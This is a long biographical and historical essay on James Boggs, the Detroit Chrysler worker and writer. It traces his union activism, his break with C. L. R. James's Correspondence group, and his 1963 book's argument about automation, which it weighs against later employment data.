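# James Boggs (1919–1993), Detroit autoworker and revolutionary writer

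## From Alabama to the Chrysler plant and the union, 1919–1961

James Boggs (1919–1993) was a Black autoworker from Alabama who spent 28 years at Chrysler's Jefferson Avenue plant in Detroit and became a writer on labor, race and revolution in the United States while working there. He never went to college, and he learned what he knew about unions as a member of one. He is known chiefly for a short book, *The American Revolution: Pages from a Negro Worker's Notebook* (1963), in which he argued that the labor movement had lost its force, that automation would leave a growing part of the population with no place in production, and that Black Americans were now the most likely source of an American revolution. Historians also consider him an early theorist of Black Power, the movement that sought independent political power for Black Americans from the mid-1960s on. Mullen (2017), in *Detroit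 Radicals' Odyssey*, ranks him as perhaps the foremost Black worker-intellectual the country has had.

### Marion Junction to Detroit

Boggs supplied most of the evidence for his early life, especially in an oral history he recorded in 1991. It exists in a short edited version, Boggs's *James E. Boggs*, and a fuller typescript, Rise Up Detroit's *Interview with Jimmy Boggs* (2024). He was past seventy and describing events half a century old, and some of his numbers are wrong. For instance, he said 43 people died in Detroit's 1943 race riot, but the official count was 34. He is, however, very specific about what he did and saw.

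Boggs grew up in Marion Junction, a mostly Black town of about 1,100 people roughly twelve miles west of Selma, the youngest of four children. He picked cotton and blackberries, and wrote letters for elderly neighbors who had never learned to write. He liked to say that whites there were gentlemen by day and Klansmen by night, and hanged someone nearly every weekend. The historian Stephen Ward, who edited Boggs's *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook* (2011), acknowledges that Boggs may have been exaggerating how often hangings took place, but considers the threat real. Lynch mobs killed seventy-eight Black people across the country the year Boggs was born. Jim Crow, the southern system of segregation by law, also kept Black people from voting. According to the biographical note to Boggs's *The American Revolution* (1963), only 130 Black residents of Dallas County were registered to vote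 as late as 1963, though they were the majority of the county's 57,000 people.

His great-grandmother, whom the family called Big Ma, had spent her childhood in slavery and lived into her nineties. When she talked about emancipation, she said that the slaveholders surrendered, never that anyone freed the slaves. Boggs took this to mean that emancipation was a victory of one side over another, and he told the story for the rest of his life.

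Boggs went to school in Selma and then in Bessemer, where he graduated from Dunbar High School in 1937. That summer he and a friend, Joe Perry, climbed onto a freight train with about fifty cents each and no change of clothes. Their money ran out on the second day. They begged at back doors, and a farmer's wife gave them cabbage and ham hocks. Boggs recalled that riding was riskier for Black men than for white men because of the Scottsboro case. Alabama had tried nine Black youths in that case on false charges of raping two white women on a freight train. If police caught Black and white hoboes together, they beat the Black ones. In Tennessee, the danger was being forced to work on a peanut farm.

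He got off the last train, from Toledo, at Ford's River Rouge plant in Dearborn. He walked down Michigan Avenue into Detroit, asking policemen the way to Theodore and Hastings streets, where his uncle lived. Ford's security men had beaten union organizers outside the plant days or weeks earlier.

Boggs was surprised to see hungry white people for the first time in Detroit's unsegregated soup lines. Down south, he said, people had been ragged but they had eaten. His uncle had been the first Black worker at the Budd Wheel plant, and the younger men in the family assumed that Budd would hire them too, but it did not. Boggs washed cars and painted rooms for about three dollars a room. A cousin who earned $25 or $26 a week at a steady job at Ford counted as a big shot.

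June 1937 is a better date for Boggs's move to Detroit than 1938, which some accounts give, because he gave the earlier date himself and it fits his graduation. The confusion probably arose because he went back to Alabama in 1938 to marry Annie McKinley and then returned to Detroit.

### The job at Chrysler

Boggs spent about the next two years working and training under the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that gave public jobs to the unemployed. He dug for curbstones on dirt streets, then painted a high school and a hospital. The WPA also sent him to the George Washington Trade School for eighteen months, where he trained as a pattern maker. Aeronautic Tool, an aircraft firm, then offered him an apprenticeship in pattern making at 60 cents an hour, and at the same time Chrysler offered him 68 cents for ordinary factory work. He took the better-paid job at Chrysler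 and never worked as a pattern maker.

The best-supported dates for Boggs's time at Chrysler are 1940 to 1968, though a Chrysler personnel record would be better evidence than anyone's memory. The strongest evidence for 1940 is Boggs's own testimony, which also places the job offers at the time when war industry "was starting". Ward's introduction to the Boggs reader gives the same year. So does Abowd's *A Black Radical's Notebook*, but it is an interview with Ward and so not independent evidence. The University of Alabama Libraries' *Boggs, James, 1919-1993* gives 1941 to 1968, and Chenault's *Grace Lee Boggs' Lifelong Call for Change* (2025), written for the Henry Ford museum, gives 1942 to 1970. The Boggs Center's *James Boggs* reports 28 years of service, which fits both 1940–1968 and 1942–1970.

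Boggs was born on May 27, 1919, according to his Alabama birth certificate, of which Ward has a copy. The date May 28 comes from the program for his memorial service and also appears in the Alabama library's entry.

The starting year affects how literally to read Boggs's often-repeated line, "Hitler and Tojo put me to work in the plant." Chenault connects his hiring with Executive Order 8802, by which President Roosevelt barred racial discrimination in defense industries. If Boggs started in 1940, he was hired before Roosevelt signed that order in June 1941 and before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The part about Hitler would still be plausible, because American rearmament sped up after the fall of France and Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build tanks for the army, but the part about Tojo would not be true of Boggs himself. The remark is more accurate about Black workers in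 general, and Boggs went on to explain it that way. The war let them into the factories in large numbers, after years in which Detroit's carmakers had mostly kept them out or in the foundries.

### Local 7

Boggs worked in the motor department throughout the war. He joined Chrysler Local 7 of the United Auto Workers (UAW), the union that had been organizing the car industry since 1935, and its "flying squadron", whose members defended picket lines across the city. The squadron also made people join the union, and Boggs called it a goon squad. Its members lined up at the gate and kept out anyone who had not paid. Some men went round the back and jumped the fence. A day or so later the squad would visit them at home and throw bricks through the windows or beat them up, and then they joined. Boggs thought more workers joined this way than by choice. When his interviewer asked whether he would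 do it again, he said "Yeah, sure", according to the Rise Up Detroit typescript.

The violence helps explain how Boggs later wrote about the union's decline. He knew that a minority of workers, not a united working class, had built the union and forced others to join, so he did not treat its decline as the loss of an earlier solidarity.

Within the UAW, Boggs sided with the faction of George Addes, the secretary-treasurer, and R. J. Thomas, the president until 1946. He remembered them as the militants and their rival Walter Reuther as the man who stopped the strikes. But union leaders had promised the government not to strike during the war, and Addes and his Communist allies defended that promise at least as firmly as Reuther did. In 1943 Reuther led the fight against their plan to bring back incentive pay, which many workers saw as a speed-up.

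Boggs most valued the wildcat strike, which workers start without their union's authorization. A foreman would give an order, or management would try to take men off the line, and the workers would refuse. The foreman fetched the superintendent, the superintendent insisted, and everybody walked out. If the company threatened to fire whoever had started the strike, nobody went back until the company dropped the threat. The haggling took a couple of days, and the next week another dispute came up. Sometimes workers walked out only because the shop was too hot. Boggs wrote that in the war years workers won the right to smoke, eat, read and even cook on the job this way.

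Boggs thought the wartime plant was the highest form of social life that industrial workers had ever made for themselves, partly because women, southerners, radicals and the occasional professor now worked side by side. Jennings, in *Wildcat! The wartime strike wave in the auto industry*, reports that women made up 23.1 percent of Detroit's workers in 1940 and 32.6 percent four years later, while the metropolitan population grew by 22 percent in three years. Boggs's account leaves out how ugly the mixing could be, although he had lived through the 1943 riot and missed more than a week of work because he could not safely cross the city.

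To show the scale of the defiance, he cited 8,708 strikes by four million workers in 1943 and 1944. The strike count matches Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which list 3,752 work stoppages in 1943 and 4,956 in 1944. But those totals cover all American industry, not just the auto wildcats he was describing, so they don't show how often Chrysler workers walked out. They also include the coal strikes that John L. Lewis's miners' union called officially. The number still supports his general point about the period, because nearly every other union had promised not to strike and most wartime strikes were therefore unauthorized.

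### Testing the restaurants

In 1946 the UAW set up fair practices committees to fight discrimination in and around the plants. By then, companies' practice of keeping Black workers in one department or job classification was a bigger problem than hiring. The committees wanted a worker with a year's seniority to have a chance at a skilled trade before someone from outside the plant did. Boggs served as secretary of Local 7's committee through the 1950s and into the early 1960s.

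The work extended beyond the plant. Ernest Dillard, a General Motors worker who moved in the same socialist circles as Boggs, chaired a committee on restaurant discrimination for the Detroit branch of the NAACP, the country's largest civil rights organization. The committee met on Friday evenings and sent mixed teams of Black and white volunteers to restaurants along Woodward Avenue known for refusing Black customers. The volunteers tried to make the police enforce the Diggs Act, a Michigan law against such refusals.

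The team asked for service and, when the staff refused, called the police to file a complaint. Boggs recalled that the officers would usually argue and ask why the team didn't eat on Hastings Street, in the Black district. The team answered that the law entitled them to eat where they were, and eventually an officer would write up the case. On Monday the team went to police headquarters to press the complaint. Once the owner had agreed to obey the law, a second team came to check whether he did, and others followed until the refusals stopped.

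The campaign was slow and took nerve. Customers talked about going home for their guns. The Hotel Detroiter served the team but salted the food, and other places smashed the team's used glasses in front of them. Boggs claimed that the campaign opened every bar and restaurant from downtown to Grand Boulevard. Ward gives a lower figure of dozens of establishments, with bowling alleys and roller rinks among the later targets. Boggs remembered the picketing starting in about 1946, while Ward, working from Dillard's papers, dates the NAACP committee to October 1949. Both may be right, since several groups tried the same thing in those years.

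Boggs said that he and the other UAW members had been "infiltrating the NAACP" to make it more aggressive. They brought habits from the shop floor, such as coming back until the other side gave in.

### "The Rise and Fall of the Union"

By the time he wrote the opening chapter of *The American Revolution*, Boggs had concluded that the UAW was finished as a workers' organization. He treated it as representative of the whole CIO, the federation that in the 1930s had organized workers by industry, whatever their trade. The chapter and the oral history together give a sequence of causes.

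The first is the dues check-off, under which the employer deducts union dues from wages and passes them to the union. Before it, officials had to collect dues from each member, and a department with a grievance could refuse to pay until they acted on it. Boggs said this "kept the union jumping like hell". He had fought for the check-off himself because it made every worker a member, but it also meant that the union received the money whether its officials did anything or not.

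Boggs argued that after the General Motors strike of 1945–46, each round of bargaining won raises or benefits but gave back some of the control over production that workers had taken during the war. In 1948 the union conceded management's right to run production as it saw fit, and General Motors accepted an escalator clause that tied wages to the cost of living. In 1950 Chrysler workers got pensions after a strike usually said to have lasted 104 days (Boggs said 117), but the younger workers saw nothing in them for themselves. That year the union also agreed to a five-year contract, which General Motors welcomed as five years of industrial peace.

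Workers kept staging wildcat strikes, now defensively. The movement peaked in 1955, when Ford and General Motors workers walked out across the country over local grievances while Reuther was celebrating a new contract. Boggs counted 700 wildcats in the Chrysler plants in three years before the union agreed that the company could warn, and then fire, anyone who started one. His figure, more than four a week across the company, is believable for Chrysler in the 1950s, but he was a participant and named no source.

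When the contract expired in 1958, the union told its members to keep working without one, and they did so for four months. The company brought in new work standards as it pleased and dared the union to strike. Time-study men roamed the plants while union representatives, Boggs wrote, hid behind pillars or in the toilets.

The check-off is the weak part of this explanation for the union's decline. If it had ended the union's militancy, the wildcats should have faded soon after it arrived, but by Boggs's own account they peaked years later. It can explain, though, why officials stopped caring whether the members were angry. Workers in the 1930s had taken control of the plants but left the owners and the state in place, and Boggs thought that any organization that fights over one part of capitalist society without taking power ends up absorbed by it. He did not blame the decline on bad leaders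 or a single contract clause, and he considered arguments about what a better leadership might have done a waste of time.

### April 1961

Boggs made this case publicly two years before the book. On April 22, 1961, *Correspondence*, the newspaper of the small Marxist group he belonged to, ran an unsigned front-page article called "End of an Era: State of the Union". The next page advertised a public meeting in Detroit at which Boggs would speak on "The End of an Epoch in the UAW". Ward attributes the article to Boggs because of that notice and the article's style, and this attribution seems right. The notice is good evidence of the speech's subject but weaker evidence of its wording.

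Boggs was still active in the union even as he declared it finished. In January he had asked Local 7's executive board to send the whole fair practices committee to a conference of Black trade unionists in Washington, and told the board that the UAW could no longer measure its concern with the race question in dollars and cents.

The union's leaders saw 1961 very differently from Boggs. The UAW's *Solidarity* (1961) described "emphatic" support in the United States and Canada for their flexible approach to that year's bargaining. In October the paper reported that the union's National Ford Council had approved a new three-year contract almost unanimously. Boggs said that the workers he knew had wanted a shorter week and an end to compulsory overtime, and that the 1961 contracts delivered neither. Both accounts can be true, since the council was made up of delegates and the union's editors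 had good reason to report the vote and omit complaints. Boggs was listening to the men around him at a shrinking Chrysler plant, and he wrote as if they spoke for the whole industry.

Labor historians have been kinder to Reuther. A reviewer at History Cooperative compared him with Lewis and judged both men to be autocrats and pioneers. Kevin Boyle defends him more fully in *The UAW and the Heyday of American Liberalism* (1995), arguing that the UAW's leaders never settled for being an interest group. In his account, they pressed for full employment, economic planning and civil rights through the 1950s and 1960s, and lost mostly because the Democratic Party they had to work through, with its powerful southern wing, would not go that far. The 1958 decision also looks less craven given that it was a recession year and the companies had lots full of unsold cars, so a strike in June would have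 helped them.

None of this quite answers Boggs's complaint about who ran the shop floor, and the contracts support him on that point. His prediction is easier to dispute. He wrote that workers had ended the era of the union, and Mullen objects that the 1960s and early 1970s were among the more militant years in American labor history, and that Black autoworkers in Detroit were responsible for part of that militancy.

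## The Correspondence group and the break with C. L. R. James, 1951–1962

In 1941, C. L. R. James, a Trinidadian writer, and Raya Dunayevskaya, a Russian-born Marxist who had been Leon Trotsky's secretary, started the Johnson-Forest Tendency, named after their party pseudonyms, J. R. Johnson and Freddie Forest. It began as a faction in the Workers Party, a small American party that followed Trotsky, moved to the Socialist Workers Party in 1947, and left the Trotskyist movement in 1951. The group then took the name Correspondence and moved its base from New York to Detroit. It published the newspaper in which Boggs declared the UAW finished.

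### What the group believed

Trotsky had held that the Soviet Union was still a workers' state, though a degenerated one, but James disagreed. Grace Lee Boggs (1993) explains in *Thinking and Acting Dialectically* that he looked at what happened to workers in production more than at who owned the factories. Russian workers still took orders from managers they had not chosen. The state had replaced the private employer, and James called the system state capitalism.

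The group reasoned that if nationalizing industry had not freed Russian workers, a party that took power and nationalized American industry would not free American ones. It concluded that workers had to make the revolution themselves, through what it called their self-activity, and that union officials and revolutionary parties mostly hindered them. It therefore welcomed the wildcat strikes of the war years. In a resolution from the end of the war, it declared that workers' councils might cover the United States within two years. Grace Lee Boggs admitted in her autobiography, *Living for Change* (1998), that this was "somewhat excessive".

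The group also believed that Black Americans' struggle was a force in its own right and did not need to wait for the unions. The group expected that struggle to stir white workers into revolutionary action. Boggs worked beside white workers every day, and by 1961 he thought this prediction had failed.

Boggs came to the group through the Socialist Workers Party (SWP). In 1948 James gave a speech in Detroit meant to attract Black autoworkers who wanted something more radical than the union or the Communist Party. Boggs and his friend Willie Lewis, another Chrysler worker, began going to the SWP's public meetings. It isn't certain that Boggs ever joined. Mullen calls him a member, while *Living for Change* describes him as attending without joining. Grace Lee Boggs, who wrote it, knew him best, but she was living in New York at the time. He became active mainly after the group had left the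 SWP.

In the fall of 1952 the group held a school in New York at which workers, women and young people taught and the intellectuals took notes. The Detroit members raised money to support Boggs's family for the two weeks he was away. He volunteered to write the daily reports and soon practically took over the leadership. He also met Grace Lee there.

### Grace Lee Boggs

Lee (1915–2015), the daughter of Chinese immigrants, had earned a doctorate in philosophy from Bryn Mawr College at twenty-five. She moved to Chicago in 1940 and joined the March on Washington Movement, which pushed Roosevelt into issuing Executive Order 8802. The campaign convinced her that Black people could force concessions from the government by acting on their own. She read German and knew Hegel's work, and she and James spent hours reading Marx's *Capital* alongside Hegel's *Science of Logic*. She took from Hegel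 the warning that ideas that are progressive in one period can become reactionary in another.

In 1947 Lee co-wrote the pamphlet *The American Worker* with Phil Singer, an autoworker. Singer, writing as "Paul Romano", described daily life in the factory, and Lee, writing as "Ria Stone", added the philosophy. She ended her part by declaring that workers had never been so ready to take on the fundamental problems of society. By 1961 her old comrades were accusing her of abandoning that belief.

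Grace Lee moved to Detroit in June 1953 to work on the group's newspaper, and Boggs proposed a few months later. The Walter P. Reuther Library's *In Memoriam* says they married in 1953, while the Detroit Historical Society's *Boggs, Grace Lee* and Ward's *The Making of a Revolutionist* (2011) give 1954. 1954 is more likely, because Ward wrote the couple's joint biography and 1953 could easily be the year of the proposal. Her autobiography says the wedding was in Toledo, Ohio, but gives no date. A marriage record from there would settle the question.

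C. L. R. James objected to Grace Lee's marriage to Boggs. He had moved to London in 1953 after losing his fight to stay in the United States. He wrote from there that she would end up following Boggs when she ought to be leading him. She agreed that she followed Boggs for about the first ten years, because he knew things about politics that she could not get from books. After that, the couple argued so hard that visitors turned from one to the other as if watching tennis.

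They never agreed about the Black church. She thought it had helped Black people hold on to a sense of their humanity through slavery and Jim Crow, while he thought it kept them submissive and that preachers were hypocrites living off poor people's money. His journalism was less one-sided. After hearing Martin Luther King speak in Washington in 1957, he wrote that King used the Bible the way Marx had used capital, and that for now it was Black Americans' best weapon.

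### The newspaper

The first issue of *Correspondence*, twelve pages long, appeared on October 3, 1953, and the paper then came out every two weeks. About seventy-five people published it. On its masthead, *Correspondence* billed itself as a paper written, edited and circulated by its readers, and workers, women, young people and Black Americans each had a section. Johnny Zupan, a Ford worker, edited the paper.

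Members of the group produced most of Correspondence by talking to workmates and neighbors, writing down what they heard and printing it as short articles and letters. Ward finds that they had little success getting readers to contribute regularly or to edit. Boggs was a rare example of the contributor the founders had hoped for, since he wrote easily and liked collecting other workers' stories. After a year he reported that members were giving more than $750 a month, or about $10 each, and that the paper had a thousand subscribers. The issue carrying his report had only eight pages because there was no money for twelve. Ward doubts that distribution ever passed five thousand.

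Postal officials barred the paper's July 24, 1954 issue from the mails on the ground that it "tended to incite murder and assassination", without identifying the offending article. Later that year the attorney general put the group on his list of subversive organizations. Government pressure sharpened existing quarrels, and in the spring of 1955 Dunayevskaya left with Zupan and about half the members. *Living for Change* dates the split to 1956, but Dunayevskaya's *The Johnson-Forest Tendency* (1972) also gives 1955. The paper stopped for two months and then came out as a thin discussion bulletin until August 1957. Regular publication resumed that year with Grace Lee Boggs as editor and James Boggs as the group's chairman.

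Boggs had signed his early columns "Al Whitney". In the first, "Talent for Sale" (January 23, 1954), he compared Walter Reuther with Walter White, the head of the NAACP. He argued that each man owed his position to a problem and would lose it if the problem were solved. A year later, in "The Stage That We Have Reached", he wrote that Black workers had once seen the CIO as a reorganization of the whole society but now saw it only as a way to make more money. They wanted recognition as human beings, he wrote, which "cannot be bought with nickels and dimes and quarters". He expected them to act increasingly on their own. James could have accepted all of this in 1955, because Boggs had not yet said that the working class would fail to make the revolution.

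### Monroe, North Carolina

From 1959 *Correspondence* covered Robert F. Williams, a former Detroit autoworker who led the NAACP branch in Monroe, North Carolina, and believed that Black people should defend themselves with arms. It reprinted articles from his newsletter, and the Boggses helped send members to Monroe to report and to bring supplies, including weapons. By Mullen's account, Williams sheltered a white couple from an angry crowd in 1961. The authorities charged him with kidnapping, and he fled the country.

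Two FBI agents came to Boggs's house on September 1, 1961. They looked to him like insurance agents or time-study men. He told them he did not know where Williams was and would not tell them if he did. When he began to ask why the FBI was so interested in this case after staying out of so many others, the agent who had been silent interrupted, "You mean Till?" White men had lynched Emmett Till, a Black teenager, in Mississippi in 1955, and a jury had acquitted his killers. Boggs printed the exchange in his column.

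In a 1962 foreword to a pamphlet on the case, Boggs called Monroe the point when Black Americans had decided to "convict their attackers on the spot". By then the paper was giving more space to such struggles and less to the factory, and James's supporters objected.

### The dispute of 1961–62

Boggs and James had already disagreed in 1956 and 1957, in an exchange that Ward's *An Ending and a Beginning* (2011) treats as the first of two debates. James thought that the Hungarian uprising of 1956, with its workers' councils, had shaken the world more than anything since 1917. The Boggses gave more weight to the revolts against colonial rule in Africa, which they linked to the Montgomery bus boycott. The two men also disagreed about automation. According to Mullen, James expected it to drive workers to act for themselves as the Hungarians had, while Boggs thought it weakened their ability to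 fight and drew them further into consumer life. No one pressed these disagreements, and James's book on Hungary, *Facing Reality*, came out in 1958 under a title Boggs had suggested, with Grace Lee Boggs as a coauthor despite her doubts.

The second debate began over the newspaper. James's side printed its letters and statements in his pamphlet *The Destruction of a Workers Paper* (1962). The pamphlet is the best evidence for the order of events, though James's supporters chose what went into it.

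One letter in James's pamphlet, signed "Frank" and dated October 8, 1961, attacked the June 3 issue. The lead article had announced a second American civil war and described the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on southern buses, as its first fighters. Frank complained that the article did not mention the working class. He granted that the Black struggle had its own value, but thought the paper's job was to connect it with the workers' struggle. Boggs had tried to do so in his column in the same issue. He had telegraphed Reuther asking the UAW to send a fleet of integrated buses to Alabama, and the union sent $5,000 to a civil rights group.

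Frank had a better argument about strikes. The paper had cited walkouts over 10,000 local grievances as proof that American workers had too few rights. He replied that the walkouts proved workers were already fighting for those rights.

Martin Glaberman, the managing editor and a loyal ally of James, answered three of Boggs's recent articles on November 11, in a letter that James's pamphlet also reprints. By Glaberman's summary, Boggs had written that American workers had never had it so good and already enjoyed "a sliding scale of socialism", but that they lacked rights, and that socialism would come when people stood up and crusaded for it. Glaberman objected that at least a quarter of the country was still badly housed and fed, and that high pay had nothing to do with socialism. He said workers lacked power, by which he meant the right to decide everything. He added that it made no sense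 to judge them by whether they said they wanted socialism, since the Cubans had made their revolution before they named it.

The argument about power was a good one, and Boggs would soon be writing about power for Black Americans rather than for workers in general. But in the printed letters, neither Frank nor Glaberman dealt with the two facts that mattered most to Boggs: the number of workers in the plants was shrinking, and many white workers were indifferent or hostile to the Black movement.

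James was conciliatory at first. On November 2 he told Boggs, who was writing an analysis of American society, that it would be welcome and could even appear in the paper as an independent view. In his letter, James set only one condition, that they not break over the foundations of Marxism. On November 20 he wrote to Grace Lee Boggs offering to put aside his other plans and work full time for the American group, but he got no reply.

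On December 10 the editorial board voted two to one, with the Boggses in favor and Glaberman opposed, that James should address the members directly and stop sending articles to the paper during the internal discussion. The articles reviewed two books by Raymond Williams, a British socialist with no connection to Monroe. On January 15, 1962, James broke off "all relations, political and personal," with everyone who supported the motion. He accused them of treating the fundamentals of Marxism as matters for discussion, and said that the building of socialism by the working class was not open to discussion.

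The motion settled only where the argument would take place, and James was free to make his case to every member. But the Boggses' position was also weak. Glaberman (1962), in *An Introductory Statement*, complains that they had put their own new ideas into the paper without consulting the group, and then kept out its founder's. He adds that a majority of the members later voted to print the articles.

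Boggs finished his paper, "State of a Nation: 1962", only at the end of December, at more than eighty single-spaced pages. He argued that American industry was now getting rid of workers and that the unions could do nothing about it. Marx had expected industry to gather more and more workers until they were numerous and organized enough to take it over. Boggs predicted that the next upheaval would come from "outsiders", the people for whom the economy had no place, and above all from Black Americans. He told the group that it needed to study American capitalism, the most advanced in the world, more than it needed another education in Marxism.

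Grace Lee Boggs later remembered that James denounced this paper and that her husband proposed the motion in response. The dates make that unlikely, at least for the finished version. In January James complained about a different document, which she had written as editor, and he had decided by November that it departed from Marxism. She seems to have confused the two papers and left out her own part in starting the fight.

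James did not answer the argument about shrinking industry in his statement. He wrote that the working class would "sooner or later" have to take the road his group was on, which was the point in dispute. Glaberman made a better reply, accusing the Boggses of confusing what rank-and-file workers wanted with the failings of their unions. Boggs had strong evidence that the UAW was no longer a revolutionary organization, but that evidence did not apply to all its members, least of all the men who kept walking out against its orders.

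In the Monroe foreword of May 1962, Boggs answered the charge that he had swapped class for race. He wrote that Black people had always made up most of the lowest layer of American workers, and that white workers had left them to the southern landowners while taking free land in the West and jobs in the new industries of the East. When northern business and the southern planters came to terms in 1877, he argued, they forced part of the working class back into serfdom on the basis of color. Boggs called this the first major defeat of the class struggle in the United States and said that Americans had mistaken it for a race question ever since. On this view, a Black revolt was already a workers' revolt, and waiting for white workers to join it made little sense.

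The Boggses left the group early in 1962 and took the newspaper with them. They could because their friend Lyman Paine, who also left, was its legal owner. Glaberman thought this was a shabby use of a technicality, since the members had always paid for and produced the paper. He kept James's group going under the name Facing Reality until he dissolved it in 1970, according to *CLR James's Disputes on Labor's Self-Emancipation*.

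*Correspondence* now became a paper of the Black movement. Reginald Wilson, one of four young Black activists who did much of the work, became managing editor in 1963. In *My Experience CLR James and Correspondence*, published in New Politics, he rejects the view that the paper was in decline and says its influence was growing. No reliable circulation figures exist to test this claim. He also remembers the paper lasting until 1967 and covering the Dodge Revolutionary Union Movement, a group of Black autoworkers, but that group formed only in 1968. Ward writes that the paper closed in 1964, when the Boggses' organizing and the demand for Boggs as a speaker left them too little time to produce it.

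## The American Revolution and the argument about automation, 1963–1966

"State of a Nation", the long paper Boggs wrote during his dispute with James, became his best-known book. After the split, he and Grace Lee Boggs passed it around among friends, including W. H. Ferry, vice president of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in California. According to Ward's introduction to the book, Ferry took the manuscript in April 1962 to Leo Huberman and Paul Sweezy, editors of the socialist journal *Monthly Review*. By August they had agreed to publish it. Boggs revised it over the next eight months and wanted to call it "But Only One Side Is Right", until Sweezy suggested *The American Revolution: Pages from a Negro Worker's Notebook*. It filled the journal's 96-page July–August 1963 issue and came out as a paperback in October.

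Boggs told his editors that he had trouble finding a title because the book was not just about race or just about work. Many people in 1963 were writing about either automation or civil rights. Ward thinks Boggs stood out because he treated the two as parts of one historical process.

### Jefferson and Trenton

Boggs defined automation as technology that replaces "individual human controls with electronic controls". He called it the most radical change in production since the assembly line, which, unlike automation, had added factory jobs. He used "cybernation" to mean automation combined with computers.

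His best example came from Chrysler, which moved the machine-shop work from its old Jefferson plant to a new plant in Trenton, about twenty miles away. The work had employed 1,800 people at Jefferson and employed 596 at Trenton, a cut of two-thirds. Trenton also supplied parts to Chrysler's other plants. If it made at least as many parts as Jefferson had, each worker produced at least three times as much as before.

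Boggs gave no source for these numbers, though he worked in the motor department and was well placed to hear them. Chrysler as a whole cut about 1,200 machining jobs, but the loss around Jefferson Avenue was larger. The old plant lost all 1,800, and anyone who wanted one of the remaining 596 had to get to Trenton.

### The argument step by step

Boggs knew that machines had always replaced workers. Farmers displaced by mechanization in the 1920s could move to the cities and work on assembly lines. But he argued that displaced factory workers had nowhere comparable to go, because industry could already make everything consumers needed. Most families had a car, a refrigerator and a television, so manufacturers had to make shoddy goods and talk people into replacing them. In the fall of 1961, Chrysler workers leaving the plant told one another that the strike could be long, since the company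 had plenty of cars in storage.

The usual answer was retraining. Boggs replied with the case of three draftsmen. An engineer used to explain an idea to the first, who made a rough sketch. The second refined it, and the third drew the exact blueprint. Now, Boggs wrote, the engineer talked into a tape recorder connected to a computer, which produced the design, and all three draftsmen had lost their jobs. Anyone who had trained as a draftsman in the meantime had trained for nothing. No computer in 1963 could turn speech into an engineering drawing, but drafting did move onto computers in later decades, and his point about retraining does not depend on when the change came.

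Marxists were calm for a different reason. They thought private companies could not afford to automate everything and scrap machinery that still worked. Boggs answered that the government was paying for automation through defense research and tax write-offs, while also setting up a committee to study what would happen to the people displaced.

These people were a new problem for capitalism. No employer could hire them at a profit, but the country could not let them die. People who still had jobs would provide most of the money to support them, through taxes, and would resent it. Boggs expected a counterrevolutionary movement of people from every class who wanted to keep the system but not pay for those it had left without work. Their opponents would begin by defending the right of the displaced to live and end up fighting for a different society.

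The first half of that forecast was fairly accurate. Anger about welfare spending was a strong force in American politics from the 1970s until 1996, when Congress limited cash aid and required recipients to work. But the politicians who passed that law assumed that jobs were available, whereas Boggs expected taxpayers to turn on the unemployed in a country where the jobs had disappeared.

Boggs argued that people's right to live should not depend on work. Machines were the product of everyone's accumulated labor, he reasoned, so everyone was entitled to what the machines produced. As a first step he proposed seniority in reverse, under which a company would release its longest-serving workers on full pay as new machines came in, with a government subsidy if necessary. He had heard a similar idea on the West Coast in 1962, where a Mexican American factory worker wanted companies to install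 machines as fast as possible and keep paying everyone they displaced. Boggs thought guaranteed pay would also speed up invention, because workers kept good ideas to themselves when those ideas might eliminate somebody's job.

Boggs recognized that this plan left out young people who had never been hired and so had no company to pay them. About a million and a half young people reached adulthood each year. Those who had never been hired would also need a weekly check, and some other way to develop the abilities and sense of responsibility that older people had acquired at work. Boggs did not say what that might be.

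These young people were the core of Boggs's outsiders. He looked to them for radical ideas because they owed the existing system nothing. The union militants only wanted their old union back. The technicians who ran automated plants had power over production, but they enjoyed their work and had never had to fight for it. Boggs admitted that the outsiders were not organized and that he did not know how they would challenge the government.

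This is the weakest step in the book. The CIO had won because its members met every day in one place and could stop production. The outsiders had neither a daily meeting place nor labor to withhold. Boggs gave good reasons to think they would be angry, but much less reason to think they could take power.

### The test of "full unemployment"

Boggs wrote that within a few years human beings would be as obsolete in production as the mule, and that America was "headed toward full unemployment, not full employment". In their foreword, Huberman and Sweezy called this phrase "an enlightening exaggeration". They accepted that automation was destroying jobs in factories, shops, offices and banks, but argued that corporations searching for profit also kept creating jobs in sales, entertainment, speculation and personal service. Although they thought most of this work was wasteful or worse, they said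 it still slowed the rise in unemployment.

The official figures support the editors. The table's 1963 numbers are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reprints the bureau's November 2026 rates and its count of 6.9 million unemployed, from which the number of people employed can be calculated.

| | 1963 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| People at work | 67.8 million | about 165 million (November 2026) |
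| Share of people aged 16 and over at work | 55.4% | 59.3% (November 2026) |
| Unemployment rate | 5.7% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Manufacturing jobs | about 15.6 million | about 12.7 million (late 2025) |
| Black people at work | about 7.1 million (all nonwhite workers) | more than 20 million (2025) |

Hiring was weak at the end of 2026, but the US was still far from full unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the expected 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

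Even the editors were too pessimistic, since they expected unemployment to keep rising and it fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. The Vietnam War helped lower it, and Boggs could fairly have cited this as support, because he had written that war contracts were keeping the economy going. But employment kept growing for decades after the war ended. Women account for most of the rise in the share of people at work. Among men, the share fell from about 77 percent in 1963 to about 65 percent in 2025, partly because more of them live long enough to retire and more stay in school. This decline is the best national evidence for Boggs, though it is much smaller than he predicted.

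He was closer to right about manufacturing, which provided more than a quarter of payroll jobs in 1963 and provides about 8 percent now. But the number of factory jobs kept rising after his book, to about 19.5 million in 1979, and imports as well as machines contributed to the later decline. The decline began earlier in Detroit, which lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, many of them to suburbs and small towns, according to the historian Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996). A Detroit autoworker in 1963 had good reason to think that factory work was ending, but Boggs wrongly assumed that the same thing was happening everywhere.

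Production continued even at Jefferson, where Chrysler assembled cars in the old plant until 1990 and then opened a replacement, Jefferson North, nearby. Thousands of people were still building Jeeps there in the 2010s.

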